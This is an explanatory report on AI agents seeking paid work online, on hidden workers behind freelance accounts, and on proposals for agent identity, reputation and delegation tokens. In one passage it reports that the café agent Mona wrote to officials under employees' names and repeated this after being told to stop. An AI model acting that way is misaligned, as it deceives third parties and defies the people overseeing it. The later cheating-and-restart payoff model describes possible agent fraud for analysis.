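*An AI agent tried to make money online for a day* (EmaadS, 2026) similarly describes agent payment systems as "built for agents to spend, not earn". The post was written by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 after a brief search for paid work. The agent found that the technology worked but that there was hardly any demand for a new seller. One day is too short to establish that demand is low, though figures from agent job boards also suggest it.

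### Job boards built for agents

One agent job board, dealwork.ai, accepts both agents and people as workers. *Welcome to dealwork.ai*, a promotional post on the site by JETTO, describes bidding, escrow and dispute handling much like Upwork's. The main difference is that an agent can read a file of instructions and register itself. Jobs start at one cent. The site takes 10% of each contract, or 3% when both sides are agents.

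Other boards work like this one until payment. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced*, a podcast episode that also promotes the company's report on the market, compares how several of them pay. *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026* (openlife, 2026) adds details from an agent that was looking for work. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn* describes a board where the buyer and the worker can each be a person or an agent.

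| Board | How it pays | What can hold up the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| dealwork.ai | Through Stripe | Owner not verified; disputes | Trends.vc, JETTO |
| Toku | 85% of the price in dollars, through Stripe Connect | Owner not verified | Trends.vc |
| TaskBounty | To a bank account, once a test confirms the code works | No bank account | Trends.vc |
| NEAR AI Agent Market | In NEAR, a cryptocurrency, or in dollars through Stripe | No payout account set up | openlife |
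| Claw Earn | In a dollar stablecoin, with automatic approval after 48 hours | No suitable wallet | openlife, AI Agent Store |
| Execution Market | In cryptocurrency | A wallet that cannot sign transactions | Trends.vc |
| Superteam Earn | To a human who claims the prize | Nobody to claim it | Trends.vc |

Boards that pay in dollars need an identified owner before they can pay out. Boards that pay in cryptocurrency can pay without one, but an exchange may later require the operator to be identified. Under Claw Earn's automatic approval, clients have 12 fewer days to review work than they do on Upwork.

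The rules can vary within one board or change quickly. Kristy AI reported in March 2026 that Superteam Earn rejected its submission because agents were not eligible. According to Trends.vc, an agent can now win there as long as a human collects the payment. But Trends.vc is not always reliable on details. For example, it puts Upwork's fee at 19.8%, though Upwork's own maximum for freelancers is 15%; it may have added the client's fees.

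Very little money has passed through these boards. Trends.vc reported that TaskMarket's homepage showed 32,000 agents online and about $2,400 paid out since launch, or 7.5 cents per agent. NEAR's market handled $16,300 across 931 agents and 2,700 jobs, according to openlife. That comes to about $17.50 per agent and $6 per job. Many of the registered agents may never have tried to work, so active agents could earn more than these averages.

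A $6 job leaves little money for running costs. Even the cheap attempts on the Remote Labor Index in 2025, which cost $2.34 on average, would use up more than a third of the pay. Jobs on these boards are probably smaller than the index's projects and cheaper to attempt, but an agent's earnings also have to cover the jobs it gets wrong.

Better-paid tasks often require something a new agent lacks. On Claw Earn, openlife's agent saw social media jobs worth $9 to $21, but most required an account with at least 1,000 followers, and it had none. It also considered fixing open-source software for rewards, but found 249 proposed fixes submitted for a single $50 payment. Several other boards it tried were inactive.

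### Agents told to earn money

Several operators have told an agent to make money and published what happened. Colony-0, which presents itself as an autonomous agent, wrote its own account. Not all the reports describe failures. *I gave my AI agent $50 and told it to buy its own computer*, a post on the website Indie Hackers, declares the experiment a success.

| Trial | Task | Duration | Earnings | Where it stopped |
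|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy's agent (Trends.vc) | Work on seven agent job boards | One night | $0 spendable, with 192 tasks awarded | Payout |
| An agent on dealwork.ai (Trends.vc) | Win contracts | Within a month | $14.99 for seven contracts, then $12.60 lost | Disputes |
| Jesse | Find any way to earn money online | 30 days | $0 | Identity checks, logins and rejected code |
| Colony-0 | Earn $100 in bitcoin | 72 hours | About $0.03 | Mostly sign-up |
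| EmaadS | Earn money legitimately | One day | $0 | Waiting for results; no verified payee |
| openlife | Survive for 30 days on $600 | Less than four days at the time of writing | None reported | Payout account not set up |
| Indie Hackers post | Turn $50 into $750 for a computer | A few weeks | Goal reached, according to the operator | Did not stop |

Andy's agent completed 192 tasks on TaskMarket and won the award for every one, yet he had nothing to spend the next morning. Trends.vc blames the payment systems of boards like TaskMarket, which expect workers to have a wallet that can sign transactions. Its clearest explanation of the problem is about Execution Market. Andy's wallet was an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange kept the secret key needed to sign for a payout.

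That is a setup mistake and has little to do with whether an agent can have a legal identity. Andy had presumably already passed the exchange's identity check, and he could have prepared a different wallet in advance. The sums may also have been tiny, since TaskMarket had paid out only about $2,400 in total. His payments from other boards were still pending when he wrote his report, so some of the money may have arrived later.

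The dealwork.ai agent's results seem to contradict Andy's conclusion that "Completion is solved, settlement is not." The agent received $14.99 in an account its owner could use, but disputes then took 84% of it. If there were no other deductions, the owner kept $2.39 for seven contracts. Trends.vc does not describe the disputes, so the clients may have been unreasonable, but either way the payout system did not stop this agent from making money.

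Jesse also blames the platforms for the failure of the 30-day trial, and is partly right, but the experiment's rules contributed too. They required the agent to skip every opportunity that involved an identity check, so it could not use the ordinary route through its operator's account. The trial could not show how much the agent might have earned that way.

The quality of the work is also in doubt. Jesse writes that the agent's code was better than that of 90% of people who fix software for rewards, but the software company Expensify closed all eight fixes the agent submitted without using any. Jesse attributes this to a review process that took days and needed more back-and-forth than the agent could manage. Clients on Upwork also ask for changes, so a verified bank account alone would not have solved this problem.

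In an earlier attempt, described in *I Built an AI Agent Army to Make Money*, Jesse ran several agents for a week and earned nothing. Jesse spent $8.20 on model fees and about six hours working on the project. At any ordinary wage, those hours were worth more than the fees.

Colony-0 earned 49 satoshis, the smallest units of bitcoin, without showing any ID, through a payment network that anyone can join. Of these, 21 were a tip for a useful bug report. The agent had tried more than 20 platforms and got into five. At three cents every three days, it would need about 27 years to reach its $100 target. The post ends by asking for donations, which gives its author a reason to dramatize the struggle.

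The two other failed attempts were too short for us to learn much from them. EmaadS entered competitions whose results were not yet out. Its agent found several kinds of work where AI was welcome, including rewards for reporting security flaws in AI software, but all were slow or highly competitive. The openlife agent found a $5 writing job with only one other bid, then got an error message because its payout account was not ready. A person could perhaps have fixed the account the same day.

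The success on Indie Hackers came from selling a product instead of doing jobs for clients. The agent wrote a set of AI prompts and offered them on Gumroad, a site for selling digital goods, where buyers could choose to pay nothing. On the first day, there were 43 downloads, and one person paid a total of $3.55. On the second day, the operator's Reddit post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views, and eight people paid. Some buyers may have paid because the story entertained them, so a later agent selling the same product might not attract them. The operator also had an interest in promoting the experiment.

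All of these accounts come from people or agents describing their own efforts, or from Trends.vc retelling them. They are more useful for locating the obstacles than for estimating what agents can earn. An operator who runs an agent through her own Upwork account could be making a good living and not appear in any of these trials, because she has little reason to publish her income, especially if her clients do not know about the agent. Most of the published failures also did not use the one route already known to work, a bank account belonging to a person or company.

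### Better-documented trials

The AI Village offers better evidence because the public can watch its agents work. In this project from the website AI Digest, several agents share a group chat and pursue a goal on the open internet for a few hours a day. In 2025, four of them chose the charity Helen Keller International and set up a fundraising page on JustGiving. They raised $300 in the first week (Binksmith, *Introducing the AI Village*) and about $2,000 over the first 30 days (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*).

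When the project repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much more capable models, the agents raised only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to fewer interested spectators, who had been the main donors the first time. In 2025, people could also join the chat and help the agents when they got stuck. The 2026 agents worked alone and spent much of their effort promoting the fundraiser to other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

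Tekofsky warns against treating the two years as a controlled comparison. Still, the agents produced better work in 2026, including several websites and a promotional video, and it did not bring in more money. Their task was also easier than a freelancer's in one respect, because donors gave through JustGiving to an existing charity and no agent had to receive a payment.

In two experiments by Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of small businesses, a company took care of the accounts. In one, Project Vend, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the agent's instructions, which were to make profits and keep its balance above zero.

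The agent faced no identity check, but it still did badly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that it sold goods at a loss, let employees talk it into discounts and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. The experiment shows that solving the payment problem does not guarantee a profit, although the agent ran on Sonnet 3.7, an old model, and a current one would probably accept the $100.

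Andon Labs later put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs formally employed all the staff and treated the café as a test, not a commercial venture. Despite the company's legal standing, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. After being told to stop, it did so again under a different employee's name.

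## Agents and other hidden workers behind a person's account

Mona, the agent in the Stockholm café, wrote under other people's names. On labour platforms, too, an agent or someone other than the account holder sometimes does the work. An identity check confirms the account holder's name, so the client assumes that this person is the worker.

The shop owner could get her $200 spreadsheet through a convincing freelancer profile in at least five ways.

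| Arrangement | Who believes something false | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A freelancer uses AI and tells the shop owner | Nobody, if the description is accurate | The freelancer, if the shop owner thinks less of the work because of it |
| A freelancer uses AI and keeps quiet | The shop owner, if she assumes the freelancer worked by hand | The shop owner, if she had ruled out AI or the invoices are confidential |
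| An operator's agent does everything under the operator's verified name | The shop owner, if she thinks a person did the work or at least checked it | The shop owner, if there are errors nobody looked for; freelancers who lose the job to the agent |
| Someone works through an account rented from another person | The shop owner and the platform, about who is working | The account holder, who answers for what happens; the shop owner, whose invoices go to a stranger; the hidden worker, who gets only part of the pay |
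| Someone works as an invented person | The shop owner, the platform, the bank and the tax office, about whether the worker exists | All of them, and anyone whose details went into the false identity |

The best-documented cases of rented accounts and false identities involve human workers, but an agent could take the worker's place in either.

### What freelancers tell their clients

Most freelancers use AI, but few tell clients without being asked. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), Hwang, Wong and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 disclosed this only if the client asked, five told clients up front, and three would not disclose it at all. The others decided case by case, or mentioned AI but stressed that they had made the final decisions themselves.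 In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer the information, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

Freelancers who don't disclose their AI use are not always trying to deceive clients. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually spot AI use from the work alone, so they may have seen nothing to disclose. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability to spot it at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. Some freelancers may also have hidden AI use that their clients would have accepted. While 78% of clients said they would permit AI, 66% of freelancers thought they had permission, though this difference was not statistically significant.

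A ban on AI can leave the client knowing even less about its use. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to admit breaking the rule, but freelancers often thought that disclosing it would only confirm their misconduct. They were more willing to disclose AI use when the client encouraged it. These are stated intentions, so actual behaviour may differ.

Policies that allowed some uses of AI caused the most confusion. Clients considered using AI to come up with ideas a major use, while many freelancers thought of early brainstorming as minor. Some policies headed "no AI" even allowed it for drafting. Hwang and colleagues recommend that clients list the specific uses they allow and forbid, and say what a disclosure should contain.

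### What platform terms say about AI output

Since April 2023, Upwork's standard contract has let freelancers use any tool the client has not expressly restricted. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) counts AI use as misrepresentation if it substantially improves a proposal or piece of work in breach of the client's restrictions, or violates someone else's rights.

The September 2025 terms' ban on passing off AI output as original work seems to go further. Eurofound says it applies "particularly" if the client has prohibited AI or the output infringes someone's rights, so it is unclear whether a freelancer breaks the rule by not disclosing AI use to a client who never mentioned AI.

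Upwork's advice is stricter than its terms. According to an undated copy of an Upwork help article, hosted outside the company's site, freelancers should always disclose AI use to clients. However, advice on a help page carries less weight than a contract. Upwork's label for agents' messages also does not appear to cover the finished file, so the shop owner mostly has to ask the freelancer or rely on their honesty.

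Fiverr, a marketplace where freelancers advertise set services, puts more of the burden on clients. It allows AI in every category and warns clients that freelancers may not disclose all their tools. A client who doesn't want AI used should say so before placing the order or immediately after, and the freelancer must then comply.

Fiverr also requires that AI support the freelancer's own skill and effort, not replace them. An operator who forwards an agent's work unread would break this rule even if the work were excellent and the client did not object to AI. In a dispute, Fiverr considers whether the work reflects the freelancer's own input, which must be hard to judge from a finished spreadsheet. If it finds that the freelancer lied about using AI, it may cancel the order, refund the client and permanently suspend the freelancer.

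Even without AI, freelancers do not always have to do the work themselves. Upwork's community rules have allowed them to subcontract fixed-price jobs, but hourly jobs only when an agency provides the service. The freelancer could therefore have passed the shop owner's invoices to a colleague without breaking that rule, and the shop owner might never have known about the colleague.

### Renting an account

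A freelancer who subcontracts work stays in charge of her own account. If she instead rents the account to someone else, she breaks Upwork's terms, even if the work is good. Upwork warns that renting out an account may also be illegal, and that she can be responsible for taxes owed and crimes committed through it.

Much of what is known about account renting comes from sites that pay people to train AI models. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined online groups where people trade accounts on these sites. They looked mainly at Outlier, a Scale AI company that hires people around the world. Outlier bases its pay on local wages, so an account in Europe or the United States can pay far more than one in India. Sellers also offered accounts for other sites, including Prolific.

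Some workers in poorer countries try to buy an account. Others, called taskers, work through an account that belongs to someone in a richer country, and the two split the pay. Reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya responded. One called the offer "not bad" but said the Canadian owner he worked with gave him 50%. On an account that paid $35 an hour, a rate one seller advertised, a 40% share would give the tasker $14 an hour and the owner $21 for lending the account.

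Some sellers cheat their customers. One took $70 from the reporters for an account, then another $30, then demanded $50 more and never delivered it. Such scams make the size of the market hard to estimate. Another trader said he obtained ten working accounts a day, but he had reason to exaggerate.

Outlier catches some of these accounts. A man who said he managed a team of taskers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch asked the company whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier replied, without answering directly, that everyone must pass an identity check and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

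People also share accounts for more sympathetic reasons. Relatives take turns on one account, and a specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants sometimes borrow a friend's delivery account for free. But a borrower can do little if the friend keeps the money, because the platform pays the account holder.

AlgorithmWatch did not report finding any agents among the taskers. Someone running agents would still have a reason to rent accounts, because platforms such as Upwork allow each person only one account, and an agent can work on many jobs at once.

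### The North Korean IT worker cases

US prosecutors have documented work under false names most thoroughly in cases involving North Korea, whose government places skilled IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies to earn money despite international sanctions. Most of these prosecutions concern company jobs rather than small freelance projects, but the employer has the same problem as a freelancer's client when someone other than the person it approved does the work. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that there are thousands of these workers and that the government takes 85% to 90% of the revenue they generate.

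Remote IT workers who earn money for North Korea depend on helpers in the United States, who make it look as though the workers live there. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one group that operated from about 2021 to October 2024. The group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and brought the North Korean government more than $5 million. The employers lost at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damages. An overseas member also took export-controlled technical data from a California defence contractor.

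In April 2026, the department announced prison sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. They and four other helpers had received nearly $700,000 in total, far less than the $5 million. By contrast, the owner of a rented Outlier account may keep half the pay or more.

Courts have punished other helpers too. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to workers hired at 40 companies, was sentenced to 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince were sentenced to 18 months each. Employers believed their staff were working at the two men's homes. Fortune (2025) reports that, in an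 earlier case, a judge ordered a woman named Chapman to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the workers for her help, and to forfeit $284,000 that was due to go to them.

*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an indictment from October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the defendants held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million in pay. The alleged scheme also put false employment records into government files under the names of more than 25 victims of identity theft. A victim might have to convince the tax office that she never received the wages.

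On the same day, the Justice Department announced that law enforcement agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. When Greig asked whether the searches were connected to the indictment, the department did not say (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026). CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigators, expected the raids to have only a limited effect.

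The FBI reports that North Koreans working under false names increasingly hire freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. An employer could then have an American name on its payroll, a North Korean collecting the pay and a Pakistani freelancer writing the code. If an AI agent replaced the freelancer, the name on the payroll would stay the same.

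### Why hidden workers are hard to detect

The FBI says no single sign reliably reveals these workers, because much of what they do looks like ordinary remote work. It advises companies to keep checking identity throughout the job and to consider several weak signs together. It also warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to harm legitimate employees and turn away qualified applicants.

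Hidden agents probably present the same difficulty. If a freelancer replies at three in the morning in flawless English, the shop owner may be dealing with an agent, or with someone in another time zone who uses a grammar checker.

In 2025, Upwork approved 32,980 of the 110,487 appeals it received against suspensions, or about 30%. Upwork reverses a suspension when it made a mistake, but also when the user clarifies something or the policy has changed. The figures cover many kinds of violation, so they do not show how often Upwork wrongly accuses someone of hiding who does the work.

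Upwork also reports that proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers fell 82% in a year, but it can count only those it has identified. It would probably not identify an agent that does decent work under its operator's real name, or a tasker whose clients never complain.

### Whether a good result is enough

Many freelancers think that how they do the work is their own business as long as the result is good. The freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed stressed that clients cared more about getting work on time than about how it was done. One of the Kenyan taskers took a similar view of rented accounts, telling AlgorithmWatch that people lost them because they submitted poor work.

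Upwork's contract data offers some support for this view. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, measured how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted client demand before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the job categories more exposed to AI, the skills and experience in a profile came to matter less and price more. Clients in those categories may now care less about who the freelancer is. Alternatively, profiles may have become a poorer guide to skill once anyone could have a chatbot write one.

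The opposing view is that clients also pay for judgement, confidentiality and someone to answer for errors. In a 2023 update, Upwork recommended that clients and freelancers who agree on privacy terms clarify whether those terms discourage sharing project details with an AI service. The shop owner's invoices might include bank details as well as addresses, so she could object to an AI service receiving them even if the finished spreadsheet was perfect.

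Suppose she next orders a Polish translation of a leaflet with her opening hours. She can't read Polish, but she could pay a second translator a small amount to check the translation. The leaflet is public, so nothing in it is confidential, and a clumsy sentence would do little damage. If an agent translated it well, she has lost at most the chance to pay less. For this job, the freelancers are right that the result is what matters.

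A contract with a Polish supplier is different because the text is private and a phrase may have two meanings with different legal effects. A good translator would notice the ambiguity and ask the shop owner which meaning she intended. An agent might ask too, but the question may go unanswered if its operator never reads the messages. A mistake could cost far more than the translation did, and the shop owner would want to know who chose the wording.

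Suppose a company pays a specialist to look for security weaknesses in its software, and she reports two minor flaws and concludes that there are no serious ones. A careless reviewer could have written the same report as a careful one, and the company might not learn which it had hired until someone broke in. To judge the report, the company needs to know what she tested and why she considered those flaws minor.

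An agent might do this better than many human specialists, and could keep a complete record of its tests. But if the freelancer hides the agent, the company can't ask for that record or refuse to let an outside AI service see its code.

The reviewer also ends up with a list of ways to attack the company. The FBI says North Korean workers almost always take data from their employers. A hidden worker who writes an accurate report could therefore do more damage than an honest reviewer who misses something.

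When something goes wrong with a security review, the company needs to be able to find the person responsible. It can trace an operator who hides an agent but uses her own verified name, whatever a court would decide about her liability. The owner of a rented account may know nothing about the review, and the company can't question an invented reviewer. An agent hidden behind its operator's real name is therefore usually less dangerous than a person using a false identity.

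## What an agent's identity could consist of

A client may know that an agent did her work and who operates that agent, but still not know whether it is the same agent that earned the reviews on its profile. Suppose an agent has finished 100 jobs like the shop owner's spreadsheet and received a good review for each. Its operator then switches it to a cheaper AI model but keeps the name, profile and reviews. The next client chooses the agent because of work that a different model did.

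Human freelancers sometimes get worse too, but rarely overnight, and they can't be copied. An operator could start a thousand copies of this agent in a morning and advertise each one with the same 100 reviews. Whether that would be honest depends on what the reviews describe.

### Who owns 100 good reviews

An agent's reviews could belong to the model, the running copy, the account or the operator. The choice determines what happens to the reviews when the model changes or the agent is copied.

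| Owner of the reviews | After the model changes | After the agent becomes 1,000 copies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The agent has none | Every copy has all 100 | So does every other operator's agent that uses the model |
| The running copy | The new copy has none | 999 copies have none | Few copies last long enough to build a record |
| The account | The agent keeps all 100 | Copies that work through the account share them | The reviews may describe a model no longer in use |
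| The operator | The agent keeps all 100 | All copies share them | One operator may run both good and bad agents |

If the reviews belong to the model, an operator with careless instructions can take credit for a careful operator's successes. A platform would also struggle to notice the overnight change. Developers often describe a model in a document called a model card, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

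*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a running copy an "instance" and defines it by a user and a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. Under that definition, an agent that did 100 jobs and opened a new session for each would be 100 instances with one review each. Someone investigating a bad delivery needs to know which session produced it, but a client choosing a worker learns very little from one review.

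Platforms already attach reviews to accounts, which is simple, and the reviews survive both changes. However, the account holder can put any agent behind the account, just as some people rent their accounts to strangers. A record tied to the operator is harder to escape, because she would need another legal identity. It is also less informative about any one agent, because an operator with an excellent translation agent may also have a poor coding agent.

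An agent's identity could also consist of its stored files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks, "If the model is replaced, did the agent migrate or die?" It answers that the agent migrates, provided its declared identity, memory and code carry over. That makes sense for an operator who wants unfinished jobs to continue, but a client has less reason to accept it because, by the paper's own account, the model shapes what the agent can do. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether an agent still behaves according to its declared values and commitments when only the model is changed, but an agent could pass that test and still do worse work for the client.

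The four answers conflict partly because clients want two kinds of information, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call "thin" and "thick" identity in *How to Count AIs*. Thin identity connects everything an agent does to a human who may have to answer for it, while thick identity separates agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough if the spreadsheet is wrong and the shop owner wants her $200 back, but she needs to know more about the agent itself to predict whether the next spreadsheet will be right.

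A platform could give her both by attaching reviews to the operator's account and recording which model and instructions produced each job. After the overnight change, the profile would show that all 100 good reviews came before it. The platform would still depend on the operator to report the change honestly.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, a new kind of company called an A-corp. Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and the law would recognise only actions that carried its digital certificate. A thousand copies of an agent acting under one certificate would count as one A-corp, and an agent that changed models would still count as the same one. Arbel and colleagues expect the managing AIs to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose the company money and computing time. Most of the case for thick identity depends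 on this prediction, and no A-corps exist yet.

### Why cheap new names weaken reputation

A freelancer with 100 good reviews has a strong reason not to take a client's money and disappear, because she would lose the work those reviews bring in. An operator who can create a new agent under a new name for almost nothing has less to lose.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, turn this into a mathematical model. In each period, an agent either works honestly or cheats once, then restarts with a damaged or empty record. In words, the two payoffs for that period are:

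Honest work = fee rate × value of business − cost of good work − cost of tying up a deposit

Cheating = (share it can take − share it forfeits from its deposit) × value of business − cost of starting again

Suppose clients entrust an agent with $1,000 of business a month. It can earn $200 honestly, or take $800 and spend $50 on a new identity. Cheating brings in $750, which is $550 more than honest work. If the agent earns nothing while it rebuilds its record, it gives up $200 a month, so cheating pays only if the new identity regains the old level of business within 2.75 months. If the agent also had to forfeit a $300 deposit, that limit would fall to 1.25 months. These figures are invented and leave out several costs, but they show why the time needed to rebuild a reputation matters as much as the price of a new identity.

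An agent with a better reputation is not always safer to hire. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good record attracts more business, which increases both what the agent could lose by cheating and what it could take. Requiring a deposit helps, but it also makes honest work more expensive, and a freelancer with little money might be unable to afford one.

Escrow already limits this kind of cheating on Upwork, but an operator could still collect the shop owner's $200 for a spreadsheet with errors that she doesn't notice in time.

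When new names are easy to get, one operator can also run many agents at once and have them praise one another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents that get around reputation systems. Honest newcomers suffer too, because clients have reason to distrust anyone with a short record, who could be someone they banned returning under a new name.

Some agent markets make new names especially easy to create. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, has separate public registries for agents' identities, feedback and proofs about their work. Anyone can read an agent's history. Gatta and colleagues call the identifier in the registry "protocol identity" and distinguish it from "economic identity", a link to someone who bears the consequences of the agent's actions. ERC-8004 provides only the identifier, so a client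 may be able to read every complaint about an agent but find no one who can refund her.

### A simulated labour market for agents

Nobody has published comparable data on agents' reputations in a large real market, so the best evidence comes from a simulation. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simplified freelance market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or gives up that round's income to train a skill. Clients cannot see how skilled an agent is. They choose mainly by a formula that combines price with the agent's reputation for that type of job:

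Score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ price)^0.4

Under this formula, halving the price helps a bid as much as raising the agent's reputation by about 59%.

In the main comparison, eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Each round had 16 jobs, and no agent could take more than three. The table shows averages over ten runs for three of the models and one of the fixed strategies.

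| Agent | Share of the market | Reputation out of 5 | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| "Greedy" fixed strategy | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |

GPT-OSS-120B won the most work by bidding far below the budget. GPT-5 came second with one of the lowest reputations in the market. A good record evidently did not guarantee much work, although this depends on how heavily the formula weights price. The models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the pattern.

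Chiu and colleagues ran a separate test that is more relevant to the agent with a thousand copies. They set up a market of 100 agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means that all agents get the same amount and values near 1 mean that a few get nearly everything. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations got a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. To reduce the risk of one well-reviewed agent taking most of the work, a platform could therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work, or limit how many jobs an account holds at once.

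The simulation also gives a reason not to attach reviews to the model. In one experiment, every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, but some had instructions to assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan ahead. Those agents won 14.3% of the market on average, against 9.7% for agents with a standard instruction to reason step by step. Their average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 compared with 2.97, so they were not clearly better at doing the work.

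AI-Work's reputation formula suggests how a platform might notice an overnight change of model. After each job, the formula multiplies all earlier evidence by a number below 1, such as 0.85, before adding the new result:

Reputation = (good evidence + W × starting estimate) ÷ (good evidence + bad evidence + W)

W determines how much the starting estimate counts. If W is 1 and the starting estimate is 0.5, an agent that has done 100 perfect jobs has a reputation of 0.93. If a new model then does the agent's next five jobs and scores 0.5 on each, the reputation drops to 0.69. A simple average of all 105 jobs would still be 0.98, and clients probably wouldn't notice the change.

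A short memory also lets agents recover their reputation quickly after a mistake, which a patient cheat could exploit. If the same agent does one job that scores zero, its reputation falls to 0.80, but ten perfect jobs bring it back to 0.91.

Chiu and colleagues left out much that matters on a real platform, including disputes, running costs and fake feedback. In the main experiments, the quality of a job came from a number representing the agent's skill, not from finished work. The agents also kept their identities throughout, so the simulation does not show what would happen to the market if agents could abandon bad records.

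### Identifiers for agents and proofs for people

A platform needs a way to recognise an agent in order to attach a record to it. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID made up of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An agent's attributes could include past incidents, test results, its instructions, and links to any agents it created or that created it. An investigator who found one of the thousand copies misbehaving could use those links to trace the others.

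A platform could trust such an ID only if nobody could alter it in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent, much as people rent out their accounts. Ordinary encrypted web connections protect against alteration, and a digital signature from the ID's author protects against forgery. Chan and colleagues suggest tying an ID to its agent by adapting existing standards that bind information about an image or text to the file itself. They recommend only limited trials for now, mainly for high-stakes uses such as financial transactions, and think services should still admit agents without IDs.

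Personhood credentials address the problem of easily created names by limiting how many a person can have. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even if they cooperate. A website could therefore allow one account per person and keep out anyone it had banned, without learning anyone's name.

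Under Adler and colleagues' proposal, the issuer would require an offline step, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document, to stop an AI from obtaining a credential. The proposal relies on cryptography to prevent forgery. A government could, for instance, offer a credential to everyone who has a tax number.

This would make it much harder for the operator in the earlier example to cheat and start again. But a client could not use it to find out which agent she was hiring, and a bank would still need the operator's real name before opening an account.

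### One delegation, from signature to revocation

Even after a platform has identified the agent and the person, it still has to check whether the person authorised what the agent is doing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for this. The plan extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for granting access and logging in. OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings with her permission, for example.

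The plan uses three digital records, called tokens. An ID token describes the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent, and can include its abilities and limits. A delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user.

Suppose the freelancer wants an agent to bid for spreadsheet jobs. She logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other websites, and the provider signs her ID token. She then registers the agent with the provider, though the agent's supplier could do this automatically. She describes in ordinary words what the agent may do, and an AI model turns her description into precise rules. She corrects the rules and signs the delegation token herself.

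The table shows what her token might contain. South and colleagues leave the exact permissions to the user, so the values are invented.

| Field | Example | What a platform does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A reference to the freelancer's ID token | Confirms with the provider who authorised the agent |
| Agent | A reference to the agent-ID token | Confirms which agent she authorised |
| Permitted jobs | Data entry at a fixed price of up to $300 | Rejects bids for anything else |
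| Permitted actions | Search, bid, send messages and deliver files | Blocks withdrawals and changes to the account |
| Spending limit | $18 a week on bids | Stops the agent after ten bids at $1.80 |
| Expiry | Seven days after signing | Refuses the token after that date |
| Revocation address | A web page that lists cancelled tokens | Checks that she has not cancelled this one |
| Signature | Made with the freelancer's secret key | Detects any change to the other fields |

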